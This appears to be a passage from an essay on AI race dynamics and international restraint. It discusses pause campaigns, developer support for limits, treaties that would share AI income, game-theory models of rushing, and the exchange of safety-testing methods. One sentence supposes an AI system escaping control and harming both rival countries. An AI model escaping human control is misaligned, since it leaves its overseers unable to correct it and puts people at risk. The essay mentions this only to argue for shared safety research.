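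A campaign for such an agreement already exists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to Roussel and colleagues, some of whom work for the institute, 64 percent of Americans in its polling thought superintelligence should wait until developers could show it was safe and controllable. The investments are harder to give up. Ferguson mentions capital spending of up to $9 trillion over five years, and much of that money may depend on the expectation of far more powerful systems.

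Some AI developers also want limits, whereas Livermore's founder looked for ways to refute nuclear winter in the 1980s. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies supported a slower pace of development, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics worry that government intervention would mainly protect established companies from new competitors. Whether they are right would depend on the details of any limit, since a rule that slowed the largest companies most would be hard to describe as protecting them.

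AI also produces gains that rivals can share. A treaty could promise each country part of the income from advanced AI, whoever built it, whereas the United States could not have shared the benefits of a first strike with the Soviet Union. The country that won the race might break such a promise if it became too powerful for anyone to enforce it, so the countries would need to start sharing before either had won.

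Safety research may be the easiest thing to share, because an escaped system would harm both the country that needed a safety method and the one that kept it secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also makes restraint more likely. In Tan's model, however, better safety makes countries deploy sooner, which leaves less time to find the remaining faults. If the chance of a safe system rises from 50 to 80 percent and the loser gets nothing, the value at which a state rushes falls from 20 to 12.5. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods. This would be a sensible start, because a test can help a rival find a dangerous fault without teaching it how to build a more powerful system.
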